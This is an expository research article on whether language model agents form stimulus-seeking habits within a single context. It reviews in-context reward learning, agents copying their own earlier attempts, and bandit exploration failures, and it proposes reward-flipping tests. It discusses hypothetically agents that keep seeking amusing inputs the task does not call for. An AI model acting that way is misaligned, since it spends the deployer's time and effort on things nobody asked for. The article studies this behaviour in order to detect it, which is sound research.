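# Do language model agents develop stimulus-seeking habits within a single context?

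## What would count as a stimulus-seeking habit

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed while people use the model. A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as a web search, and uses the result to choose its next action. A run can last for hundreds of actions, during which the agent encounters inputs that have little to do with its task, such as a joke on a web page, a picture or a line of praise from a user. A stimulus-seeking habit would be a growing tendency to act in order to encounter such an input again, because the agent has encountered it before and not because the task calls for it.

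People form stimulus-seeking habits with their phones, as laboratory rats do with levers. To test whether an agent can form one within a single run, a tester has to know where in the agent the habit could be stored and needs a definition strict enough to exclude several things that look similar from outside.

### How an agent changes while its weights do not

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, combines the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into a prompt. The model responds with either a tool call request or a final answer to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous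 prompt, so the record of the run keeps growing.

The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the model as a function from a prompt *p* to an answer *a*:

$$f(p) \rightarrow a$$

Anything that carries over from one step to the next must be in the next prompt, so the agent's behaviour can change even though its weights are fixed. At step 500 the function *f* is the same as at step 1, but the prompt now contains 499 actions and their results, and a different input can produce a different choice.

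Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as the set of tokens (words and word fragments) available to the model when it generates output. An agent's context includes its instructions, tool definitions, outside data, message history and any images. The context has a maximum size. When a run approaches that limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary so the run can continue. Anthropic's coding agent keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in its summary and drops redundant tool output. Resetting the session discards everything in the context except notes the agent has saved to a file.

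Behind the text lies a second record, the KV cache. At each step a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, computes a weighted sum over all tokens so far:

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a "value" vector for token *j*, and the weight $\alpha_{tj}$ depends on how well a "key" vector for token *j* matches a "query" from the newest token *t*. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the system can store them in a KV cache and reuse them. The system writes to the cache once per token and reads all of it at every later step. Based on the figures in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), Llama-3-70B stores 0.33 MB per token, or about 33 GB for a run of 100,000 tokens.

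The same model and the same text ordinarily produce the same cache, so a saved transcript is enough to rebuild the agent's state. An experimenter can, however, change the cache without changing the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) gave models fixed descriptions of two meaningless "zones". While a model processed the passages about one zone, they added to its internal activations a vector derived from positive and negative passages, and they switched it off before the model chose between the zones. Only the cache differed between conditions, yet the choice shifted reliably in five of seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). A run's history can therefore influence choice through values that don't appear in the transcript. But this difference came from a deliberate intervention, and an unmodified agent's cache holds only what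 the model computed from its context.

### Reward, reinforcer, preferred input

"Reward" means different things in work on language models. In training, it is a number that an algorithm uses to compute changes to the weights. Training is over by the time an agent starts on a task, so the agent receives no such number. A score written into the context, such as "+10 points", is text that changes no weights and can affect the next action only in the way that other text can. When such scores do change a model's choices, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. "Reward" can also mean an input that the model prefers, which it picks more often than an alternative even though the input may carry no score.

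Training can leave a model with preferences, which is one reason people confuse them with habits formed within a context. Berg and Kaiser compared training stages of one model, OLMo-2-32B. Their hidden vector had almost no influence on choice in the base model and a small influence after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. The influence emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A preference that appears during a run may therefore come from training, even though the run itself doesn't change the weights.

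The idea of a reinforcer goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, in which a reinforcer strengthens the link between a situation and the response that produced the reinforcer. For agents, it is enough to define a reinforcer as an input that makes an action more frequent because it followed that action. Only the agent's behaviour can show whether an input is a reinforcer, so "+10 points" does not count if the agent goes on choosing as before. A dull status message does count if it makes the agent repeat the call that produced it.

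The stimulus in "stimulus-seeking" is an input that the agent can bring about by its own action. Psychologists would call this an "outcome", like the food that follows a response, and they use "stimulus" for the cue that comes before the response.

### Habits and goals in animals

Researchers who study animal learning divide learned actions into goal-directed actions and habits, and *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews the evidence. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it expects a particular outcome and values it. A habit is an action that the situation triggers after long practice, without regard to the outcome. The two can look exactly alike, so a rat pressing a lever for food might be doing either.

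The devaluation test distinguishes habits from goal-directed actions. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, experimenters then pair the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, until it rejects them. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and keeps its taste for the food. Both groups then return to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they were pressing for the pellet. If they press just as much, the pressing is a habit. Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with little training pressed less for one flavour of liquid food after filling up on it for 45 minutes.

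The lever must deliver no food during the test, because a pellet would let the animal learn anew. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that even heavily trained animals adjust quickly once pressing brings them the spoiled food. An agent usually sees the result of its action in its context immediately, so a test that leaves those results visible would correct the behaviour it is meant to detect.

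Repetition alone does not make a habit. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone sounded. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the pellets were devalued, whereas rats with continuous access to a lever can form a habit within about 360 rewarded presses. The difference depended on predictability. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought a chance to earn a pellet, but their pressing remained goal-directed when only half of the tones did. We therefore can't infer much about why an agent does something from how often it has done it.

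Failing the devaluation test is also weaker evidence of a habit than it looks, because an animal may keep pressing when it is confused or has forgotten, as Balleine and Dezfouli note. Experiments with people support this. In earlier studies, participants ate a snack until they tired of it, and most were classed as habitual after a single day of practice. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) used money instead, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of their 107 participants adjusted their responses, and habit-like responding was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, including people who had misunderstood the instructions.

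A language model could keep returning to a worthless input only because it is poor at learning to hold back. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 300 short items. Some items paired a cue with a good or bad consequence and later checked the model's first action when the cue returned. Models succeeded 75.0% of the time when the lesson was to prefer something and 17.6% of the time when it was to hold back. The contexts were only about 500 tokens long, so these figures may not carry over to long runs.

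### Wanting and liking

Seeking something is also different from enjoying it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes experiments that separated the two in rats. His group measured liking by reactions such as lip-licking, which rats show at a sweet taste much as human infants do. When the group removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains, the rats lost all motivation to eat but reacted to sweetness as before. Stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode made rats eat avidly but produced no extra sign of liking. Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s, he and most neuroscientists thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal.

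Berridge and Terry Robinson used this finding to build a theory of addiction in which drugs can make the wanting system over-reactive, so that craving grows while pleasure stays level or falls. Among Parkinson's patients on newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, for example, 15% or more develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these things more. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues against so sharp a split between wanting and liking, because the same specification of a reward accounts for both working to get it and the emotion on receiving it.

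Language models have no dopamine, and we can't conclude anything about their experience from this. A tester also can't infer from a model's high rating of an input that an agent will seek it out, or from an agent's repeated return to an input that it rates the input highly.

### A working definition

The definition below is a proposal for agents, not an established standard. It counts behaviour as a stimulus-seeking habit if four conditions hold together:

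1. The agent's contact with the stimulus rises during the run.
2. Earlier contact with the stimulus causes the rise.
3. The task does not explain the rise.
4. The seeking persists when the stimulus loses its value or comes at a cost.

Contact is measured relative to opportunity, since an agent cannot open a link it never sees. The causal condition requires that the stimulus itself cause the rise in contact. The condition fails if contact rises only because the run is long or because the context contains many similar actions. None of the conditions requires the agent to enjoy the stimulus.

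The persistence requirement is broader than the laboratory definition of habit because it covers two behaviors that psychologists separate. An agent may keep seeking an input after the input has become worthless, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat. Or it may give up points or time for an input it still prefers, in which case it may be pursuing that input deliberately, as a goal. Both matter to someone who has deployed the agent, because the agent is spending effort on something nobody asked for, but a tester should report which of the two the agent showed.

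Three other processes can produce a similar record of behavior. The agent may be sensibly pursuing a reward that someone assigned to it. It may have a fixed preference from the first step and get more chances to act on it later. Or it may be copying earlier actions because they appear in its context, whether or not they led to anything good.

### An agent and an entertaining website

Suppose a research agent works through 1,000 steps. It opens an entertaining website 10 times in the first 500 steps (2%) and 50 times in the last 500 (10%). If the steps were independent, the difference would be more than five standard errors, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But each step depends on the ones before it, so a single run is closer to one observation than to a thousand, and the tester needs several runs before interpreting the rise.

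The most benign explanation is that the task rewards the visits. Perhaps the user wanted a report on internet humour, or the instructions gave credit for every source consulted and the site was an easy place to find sources. The agent tried the site, found that it helped with the task and went back. In that case, earlier contact with the site did cause the rise in visits, and the agent did learn something in context, but the task fully explains the behaviour. The visits should become less frequent once the agent knows that they are no longer rewarded.

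If the agent's preference is fixed, its visits to the site rise only because it has more opportunities to open it. Suppose links to the site appeared on 20 steps in the first half, while the agent was reading technical papers, and on 100 steps in the second half, when it had moved on to general web searches. If it opened the site at half of its opportunities both times, its visits would rise from 2% of steps to 10% even though its preference had not changed.

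Copying is harder to rule out. The agent's first ten visits remain in the context as examples of what it does, and language models tend to continue patterns. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, where they used the number of times a model repeated a measurement as a sign of its persistence. They warned that models can get stuck in loops of identical output, so the count does not separate habitual from deliberate behaviour.

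If the agent opened the site at each step with a probability equal to the share of earlier steps on which it had done so, the rate would drift up or down in single runs, but the average over many runs would stay at the starting 2%. If the average rises to 10%, the agent is either repeating its visits more often than their share of the record would predict, or something other than copying is causing the rise. Changing the content of the pages is a better test, because an agent that only copies its record would return just as often if the same visits had brought up blank pages.

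An agent with a stimulus-seeking habit would open the site at a growing share of its opportunities, and that share would grow faster after entertaining pages than after dull ones. The agent would also keep opening the site after learning that nothing was left on it, or when every visit used up a step it needed for the report.

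## Testing whether a model learns from rewards in its context

An agent cannot form a stimulus-seeking habit within a run unless the results of its earlier actions affect its later ones. Researchers have mostly studied this influence with explicit scores, because a score is easy to change without changing the rest of the context.

### A policy that changes with its context

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A neural network's policy depends on its weights, θ. In-context reinforcement learning leaves θ fixed and gives the policy a second input, the context:

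$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t, C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (S_t, A_t, R_{t+1})$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ is the action, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows, and $C_t$ is the record so far. The symbol ⊕ appends the newest step to that record. In a coding task, the state might be a programming problem, the action a complete program, and the reward the share of tests that the program passes.

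Researchers often treat rising rewards as evidence that a model learns from the rewards in its context, but the rise might also come from seeing its earlier attempts, whatever rewards they received. A stricter test compares two contexts, *C* and *C′*, with the same states and actions but different rewards. The model learns from reward if changing the rewards shifts its choice probabilities towards the actions with higher rewards.

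Some networks are trained specifically to learn from rewards in their context. Algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer on the complete learning histories of another reinforcement learning algorithm. The actions in those histories improve over time, so a network that predicts them well also learns to continue the improvement. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies another design, the decision-pretrained transformer, which learns to predict the best action for a task from a record of play that may be random.

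Networks with this training do seem to learn from rewards. Laskin's group tried theirs on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") and must discover their payoffs by trying them. The networks improved even when the best arms were the opposite of those in training, so they can't simply have memorised the answers, as Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Is Enough*. Their learning still isn't ideal. When Chen and colleagues altered records of bandit play in ways that should not matter to an ideal learner, such as reordering the steps, the choice probabilities of decision-pretrained networks shifted systematically. This happened even when the networks scored almost as well as Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm.

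Ordinary language models get no such training. They learn to predict the next token in text, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Historical Data* points out that training this way on records of mediocre play amounts to imitation. But *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a single simplified attention layer can mimic a reinforcement learning algorithm on certain bandit tasks with the right pretraining. The architecture can therefore do the computation, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model trained on ordinary text does.

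### Evidence that prompted models learn from reward

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned text classification into a bandit task. For example, a model has to pick the topic of a bank customer's message from a long list. The reward shows whether the choice was right, but the model does not see the correct topic after a mistake. Models of 500 million to 70 billion parameters improved at such tasks as they gathered experience, and the gains disappeared when the researchers removed or inverted the rewards.

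How the researchers built the context made a large difference. Simply adding every past episode made learning unstable. Better versions kept only the episodes in which the model had been right, and the best also drew a fresh random sample of those episodes for each new message. The models learned little from their mistakes. Filtering out failures weakens the result as evidence about the model itself, because the harness has already used the reward to choose what the model sees. The model is left with correctly labelled examples, which language models are known to learn from well. Inverting the reward in such a system would also change which examples the model sees.

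Song and colleagues keep failed attempts in the model's context. After each attempt at a task, the model gets a numerical score and then sees the task again with all its earlier attempts and their scores, each labelled "Reward". They also instruct the model either to try something different or to improve on its best attempts. In one version they alternate between these two instructions, and in another the model decides which to follow.

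They tried the loop on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and scored its own steps from 0 for "impossible" to 3 for "sure". Within 50 rounds it had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. In ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with the loop than with rival methods. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B went from 22.5% to 46.7%. When that model reasoned at length before answering, it reached 80.0% with scores and 83.3% with Self-Refine, a rival method in which a model criticises its own answers in words and receives no score.

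Song and colleagues tested whether the rewards mattered. The model's performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and also when they left out the scores and only asked the model for something different each time. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, because zeros mark every attempt as a failure rather than removing the scores, and the condition without scores also used a different instruction. They did not swap high scores for low ones.

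Results from a task in which models had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after their training are harder to explain away. The models could not have known the contents, yet they kept improving for 200 rounds, while independent sampling and verbal self-criticism levelled off. Copying earlier attempts at random would not favour the better ones. However, the score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version, so longer answers would also raise it. A run with flipped scores would show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

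### The same attempts with different scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of comparison in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where a program's score is the share of tests it passes. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, attempted each task repeatedly, and its attempts accumulated in the context with either their true scores, flipped scores (0.9 became 0.1), random scores or no scores. A baseline model saw no earlier attempts.

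With true scores, the model clearly beat the baseline on all three sets of tasks, as Song's group would predict. But it also did so with flipped scores, random scores and no scores. Flipping the scores made it slightly worse on the Python problems, and the other conditions were statistically indistinguishable from true scores. True scores could still have helped modestly. On MBPP+, the pass rate was 0.028 higher with true scores than with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.042 to 0.098.

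In these runs, the scores could also influence which attempts the model made next, so the contexts differed between conditions in more than the scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore took five attempts at each problem, showed the same five under every condition and changed only the scores. They did this with six models on 30 problems from each Python set, for 360 task-model pairs. The table sums their results across the two sets.

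| Model | No improvement over baseline | Improved regardless of reward | Improved only with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| **All pairs** | **213** | **133** | **14** |

The last column contains the pairs in which true scores beat the baseline and both the flipped and the random scores. If scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would come out on top in about a third of the improved pairs by chance. They did so in 14 of 147. Ties lower that expected share, because they count as improvement regardless of reward, and a problem on which every version passes all the tests cannot reveal an effect of the scores. The 213 pairs without improvement provide little evidence about reward either way.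 Still, the more capable models benefited more from seeing earlier attempts but were hardly more sensitive to the scores.

### How strongly one attempt attracts the next

If the scores explain so little, the model may be repeating what it sees. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a problem, without their scores, into Qwen-3.5-9B's context and had the model write 500 new programs. Of these, 34.3% had the same structure as one of the ten attempts, more than double the 16.3% when the model saw only the problem.

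A second measure, the leave-one-out difference, captures how much a single attempt attracts the model:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

Here τ is one attempt, *q* is the problem with its instructions, and *M* is the set of attempts in the context. The formula compares the log-probability of writing τ when τ is in the context with the log-probability when it is not. Both terms are averages over the program's tokens, so programs of different lengths are comparable.

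For the lowest-scoring attempt, the difference was 0.416 when no scores were visible. Since $e^{0.416} \approx 1.52$, having the attempt in context made each of its tokens about 52% more likely on average. A token with a probability of 0.60 without the attempt in context would have a probability of 0.91 with it. Adding the attempt's true, low score reduced the difference to 0.360, which would give the same token a probability of 0.86. Labelling the attempt as the best instead raised the difference to 0.474, which would give a probability of 0.96. The scores therefore changed the probabilities in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but most of the increase came from having the attempt in context.

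Kwon and colleagues put the effect of reward at 14% of the effect of exposure, dividing the largest change that a score produced, 0.058, by 0.416. Comparing the true score with the flipped one seems fairer, because only the score's value differs. That gap is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of exposure. For the best attempt, reward appears to matter even more in the programs the model wrote. The model replayed that attempt in 1.1% of programs when it wasn't shown, 1.8% when it was shown without a score, 3.0% with its true score, and 1.6% with a flipped score. These percentages are small, but they suggest that 14% is too low as a general estimate of how much reward matters.

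Other features of the context had larger effects than the scores. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the rate at which the model replayed it from 3.0% to 13.2%, and adding five extra copies raised the rate to 22.8%. Discouragement had very little effect, as the model still reproduced an earlier attempt in about 27% of its programs when every attempt had a score of zero, and in about 30% when it was explicitly told to try something different. A failed action in an agent's record can therefore make the agent more likely to fail the same way again.

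When a written summary of what had gone wrong replaced the attempts, replay fell to about 12%, below the rate for a model that had seen only the problem. An agent may therefore copy itself less after its harness compacts the history into a summary, so a repeated action that fades at that point doesn't necessarily show that the agent has lost interest.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports a related pattern in agents that store records of past tasks outside the context and retrieve them to help with new ones. The more a new task resembled the task in the retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the output in that record, which the paper calls "experience-following". Similar tasks often call for similar answers, so this correlation is weaker evidence of copying than an experiment that adds or removes the record would provide.

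### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the harness or the model uses the reward. In Monea's better-performing methods, the harness used it to choose what the model would see. Kwon and colleagues also found that this kind of selection helped, since contexts built from the highest-scoring attempts led to better programs than contexts built from the lowest-scoring ones. Selecting by reward can improve a system even if the model doesn't use the scores. Someone testing an agent needs to know whether its harness filters or ranks past actions, because either could produce something like a habit on its own.

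The tasks also differ in how much a model can learn from the reward. A model can't work out an arbitrary set of labels from its training, so it depends on the feedback. When it writes a short Python function, it already knows roughly what to write, and a pass rate adds little. Kwon and colleagues suggest that scores in the context don't easily override what a model already tends to do. If so, an agent should learn more easily to seek a stimulus it already likes than one it would normally avoid, although their experiments did not test stimuli of this kind.

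Differences in the wording of the instructions are a less likely explanation. Song instructed the model to explore or to build on its best attempts, but Kwon and colleagues found the same insensitivity to reward with instructions to explore, exploit or reason about the scores. The form of the feedback may matter more. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with the words "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", flipping the labels did hurt performance. Agents at work mostly receive feedback in words, such as an error message or a user's thanks, so results from bare numbers may underestimate how much agents respond to feedback.

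Reasoning might also help. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought about the earlier attempts before writing its program, it reproduced the best attempt in 5.7% of programs and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This is a much clearer preference for success, but no condition combined the thought with flipped scores, so the model may have judged the code itself rather than relied on the scores. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering in the fixed-record experiment, but they rarely depended on the true scores.

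Model size remains the largest gap. Kwon and colleagues tested open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and three smaller commercial ones. Song's group used GPT-4.1 for its headline results, and Monea's group found that the ability grew with scale. Earlier research on learning from labelled examples also suggests that large models rely more on the labels than small ones do. A frontier agent may therefore use its rewards even though Qwen-3.5-9B mostly ignores them.

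A model's activations also provide evidence that feedback affects more than copying. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen3-8B as it processed conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from replies of +1 or −1. In paragraphs the assistant wrote after discovering the rule, they compared activations before and after the point where it satisfied the rule. The difference gave them a direction in the model's activations that also distinguished the two parts of a paragraph for rules they had not used to find it.

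Adding this direction to the model's activations while it solved mathematics problems made it less likely to abandon its current approach, and subtracting the direction made the model backtrack more. The model therefore has an internal signal of success that influences whether it persists. But strengthening the signal on one option in a list did not make the model choose that option more often, so this experiment gives no evidence that the signal makes an option attractive. The signal seems to reflect confidence in the current course of action.

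### Unequal weight for wins and losses

When a model does respond to rewards, it may not weigh them evenly. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early model, Claude v1.3, choose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid either $0.50 or nothing. They described its choices with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard model of learning in psychology, in which the expected value *V* of a machine moves towards each new payoff *r*:

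$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(r_t - V_t)$$

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves. The best fit used a rate of 0.87 after outcomes that were better than expected and 0.10 after outcomes that were worse. Suppose a machine starts with an expected value of $0.25. One win raises this to about $0.47, and six losses in a row would then bring it back to $0.25. People in similar experiments also learn more from better-than-expected outcomes, but the difference is smaller. The asymmetry reversed for the machine that Claude had not chosen and disappeared when someone else made the choice.

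A learner like this would be prone to stimulus-seeking, since one good outcome would outweigh several bad ones. However, this kind of analysis can find a bias in an unbiased learner, as Godara (2025) showed in *Bias or Optimality?* by simulating an unbiased statistical learner on a two-armed bandit task. Such a learner gives each new outcome less weight as evidence accumulates, so it switches arms less and less often, and the reduced switching appears in the analysis as weaker learning from bad outcomes. A model that copied its own previous choices would also switch rarely, and Schubert's experiment did not include a condition with flipped payoffs, which could reveal such copying.

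Later models also tend to stick with early choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two arms, X and Y, with equal chances of reward. The models almost always chose X on the first trial, and early rewards from X led to a lasting preference for it. At a high randomness setting, choices averaged 50% for each arm across runs, but individual runs were lopsided, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points compared with 18 for people. When one arm really was better, models at less random settings chose it at least 95% of the time and rarely checked the other. A run that settles on X after a few rewards could be the start of a habit, but it could also come from an initial bias towards X that the model then reinforces by copying its earlier choices.

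The value a model gives to an outcome can also depend on what it appeared next to. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, trained four models of that time on fixed pairs of slot machines and then offered them new pairings. They described the value of a payoff as a mixture:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x^{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x^{\text{rel}}$$

Here $x^{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff relative to everything the model has earned so far, $x^{\text{rel}}$ is the payoff relative to the other machine in that round, and ω is the weight on the local comparison. Suppose one machine pays $20 beside one that pays $15, and another pays $30 beside one that pays $35. If ω is large, the model will later prefer the $20 machine to the $30 one, because the $20 machine paid more than the one beside it.

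In one of the five tasks, a perfect player would have picked the former local winner in 62.5% of the new choices. The models picked it 72.1% of the time, and 92.6% of the time when the record included which machine had paid more in each round. The models also showed the bias in three of the other tasks when the record included such comparisons. If newer agents share this bias, a mildly amusing page could reinforce behavior more strongly in a run full of error messages than among other amusing pages.

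Option names and the sign of rewards can also affect a model's choices. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that meaningful option names made models explore less, which helped when the names pointed to the better option but seriously hurt performance when they did not. Negative rewards led to much more exploration than formally equivalent positive rewards. These results are tentative because there were few repetitions, but they are a reason to rotate action names and use the same numerical range in every condition of a test.

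### Flipped-reward and no-reward arms

To find out whether an agent learns from reward, a tester should always run it with true rewards, with flipped rewards, with a history but no rewards, and with no history. Suppose an agent chooses between tools A and B, and the tester writes a record of 14 calls to A and six to B. The agent might pick A next in 50% of trials without the record and in 70% with the record but no scores. If that rises to 74% when A has the high scores and falls to 66% when B has them, seeing the record accounts for 20 percentage points and the rewards for four in either direction. A tester with only the 50% and 74% figures might attribute the entire increase to reward.

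Kwon and colleagues found replay rates of 3.0% for true scores and 1.6% for flipped scores. An 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,800 independent samples in each condition. The order of the record should vary across samples because the model is strongly biased toward the final attempt.

Fixed records give the cleanest comparison, but they leave out a feedback loop that could matter in long runs. An agent that slightly prefers rewarded actions adds more of them to its context, and copying from that context can then make them even more frequent. The tester should therefore also run the agent from start to finish under each reward condition and compare how its choices change over time.

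Many stimuli that might attract an agent have no score to flip. If tool A returns a joke and tool B returns a dull status message, the tester can swap the two results throughout the record without changing the sequence of calls. In the no-reward arm, both tools return blank results. An agent that responds to the joke should shift towards whichever tool returned it in the record.

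## Testing whether a model explores its options

An agent that learns from its rewards may keep choosing one option because it prefers what that option returns, or because it stopped trying the others before it could learn that they were better. A log of its actions looks much the same either way. Researchers study the second possibility with bandit tasks.

### Bandit tasks and regret

In a basic bandit task, each arm *a* gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability $\mu_a$ and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the reward from the arm it chose, so it can learn about an arm only by choosing it. Exploring an uncertain arm therefore uses up a turn that could have gone to exploitation, which means choosing the arm that looks best.

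Regret is the expected payoff that an agent loses by not choosing the best arm every time:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best arm's probability of paying, $a_t$ is the arm the agent chooses in round *t*, and *T* is the number of rounds. In the main task of *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), one of five arms paid with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always chose a worse arm would have a regret of 20, and one that chose at random would average 16. The regret of a good bandit algorithm grows only with the logarithm of *T*, while the regret of an agent stuck on a worse arm grows by 0.2 every round.

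### How a greedy agent gets stuck

A greedy agent tries each arm once and then always chooses the arm with the highest average payoff so far. Suppose the best of the five arms pays nothing on its first try, which happens with probability 0.4. The probability that at least one of the other four pays on its first try is $1 - 0.6^4$, or about 0.87. The probability of both is

$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 0.35$$

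The best arm now has an average of 0. The other arm has produced a reward once, so its average will stay above 0 no matter how often it fails. The agent therefore never chooses the best arm again.

A greedy agent can also abandon the best arm after an early win and a few losses. In 48% of the runs simulated by Krishnamurthy's group, it never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds of a 100-round task.

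This agent would pass a flipped-reward test because its choices exactly follow the rewards in its record. It has no preference for the arm itself and would switch as soon as another arm had a higher recorded average, but its own choices prevent that from ever happening.

### Upper confidence bound

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) avoids lock-in by giving each arm a bonus for uncertainty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, use this version:

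$$A_t = \arg\max_a \left( Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}} \right)$$

$Q_t(a)$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has chosen it, *t* is the total number of choices, and *C* sets the weight of exploration. An arm's bonus shrinks as the agent chooses that arm and slowly grows while the agent chooses others.

Suppose *C* is 0.5 and only arm B gives a reward when the agent tries each arm once. The agent then chooses B four more times, getting one reward followed by three failures. After these nine choices, B has an average of 0.4 over five tries and a bonus of 0.33, for a score of 0.73. Each of the other arms has an average of 0 over one try and a bonus of 0.74, so UCB returns to them, including the best one. A greedy agent would stay with B forever.

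### GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

Krishnamurthy's group gave the five-armed task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023. They varied five features of the prompt, for 32 designs in all:

- The arms were either coloured buttons or advertisements to show to users.
- The prompt either did or did not mention the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history was either a list of every past round or a summary with each arm's count and average.
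- The model gave either a single arm or a probability for each arm.
- The model either answered directly or reasoned first.

Most runs lasted 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs per setup. GPT-4 was expensive, so the group tried only ten representative setups with it.

Nearly every setup failed in one of two ways. In a "suffix failure", the model never chose the best arm again after some point in the run. In a "uniform-like failure", it kept choosing all the arms about equally often. The table compares three GPT-4 setups with standard algorithms. A value of 1 in the third column would mean that the agent chose every arm equally often.

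| Agent | Runs that ignored the best arm in the second half | Use of the least-chosen arm, relative to an even split | Choices of the arm with the highest average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt, giving probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

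With the plain prompt, GPT-4 locked in about as often as the greedy algorithm, and in a longer test of 500 rounds it did so in more than 60% of runs. But it chose the arm with the highest average only about half the time, so greedy choices can't fully explain the result. It tended to stay with one arm for many rounds even when another arm had a better record, as a model that copies its earlier actions would.

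GPT-4's median run with the plain prompt earned more reward than UCB's median run, because the GPT-4 runs that found the best arm early rarely left it. A tester who looked only at median rewards over 100 rounds would have missed the problem and rated GPT-4 the better explorer.

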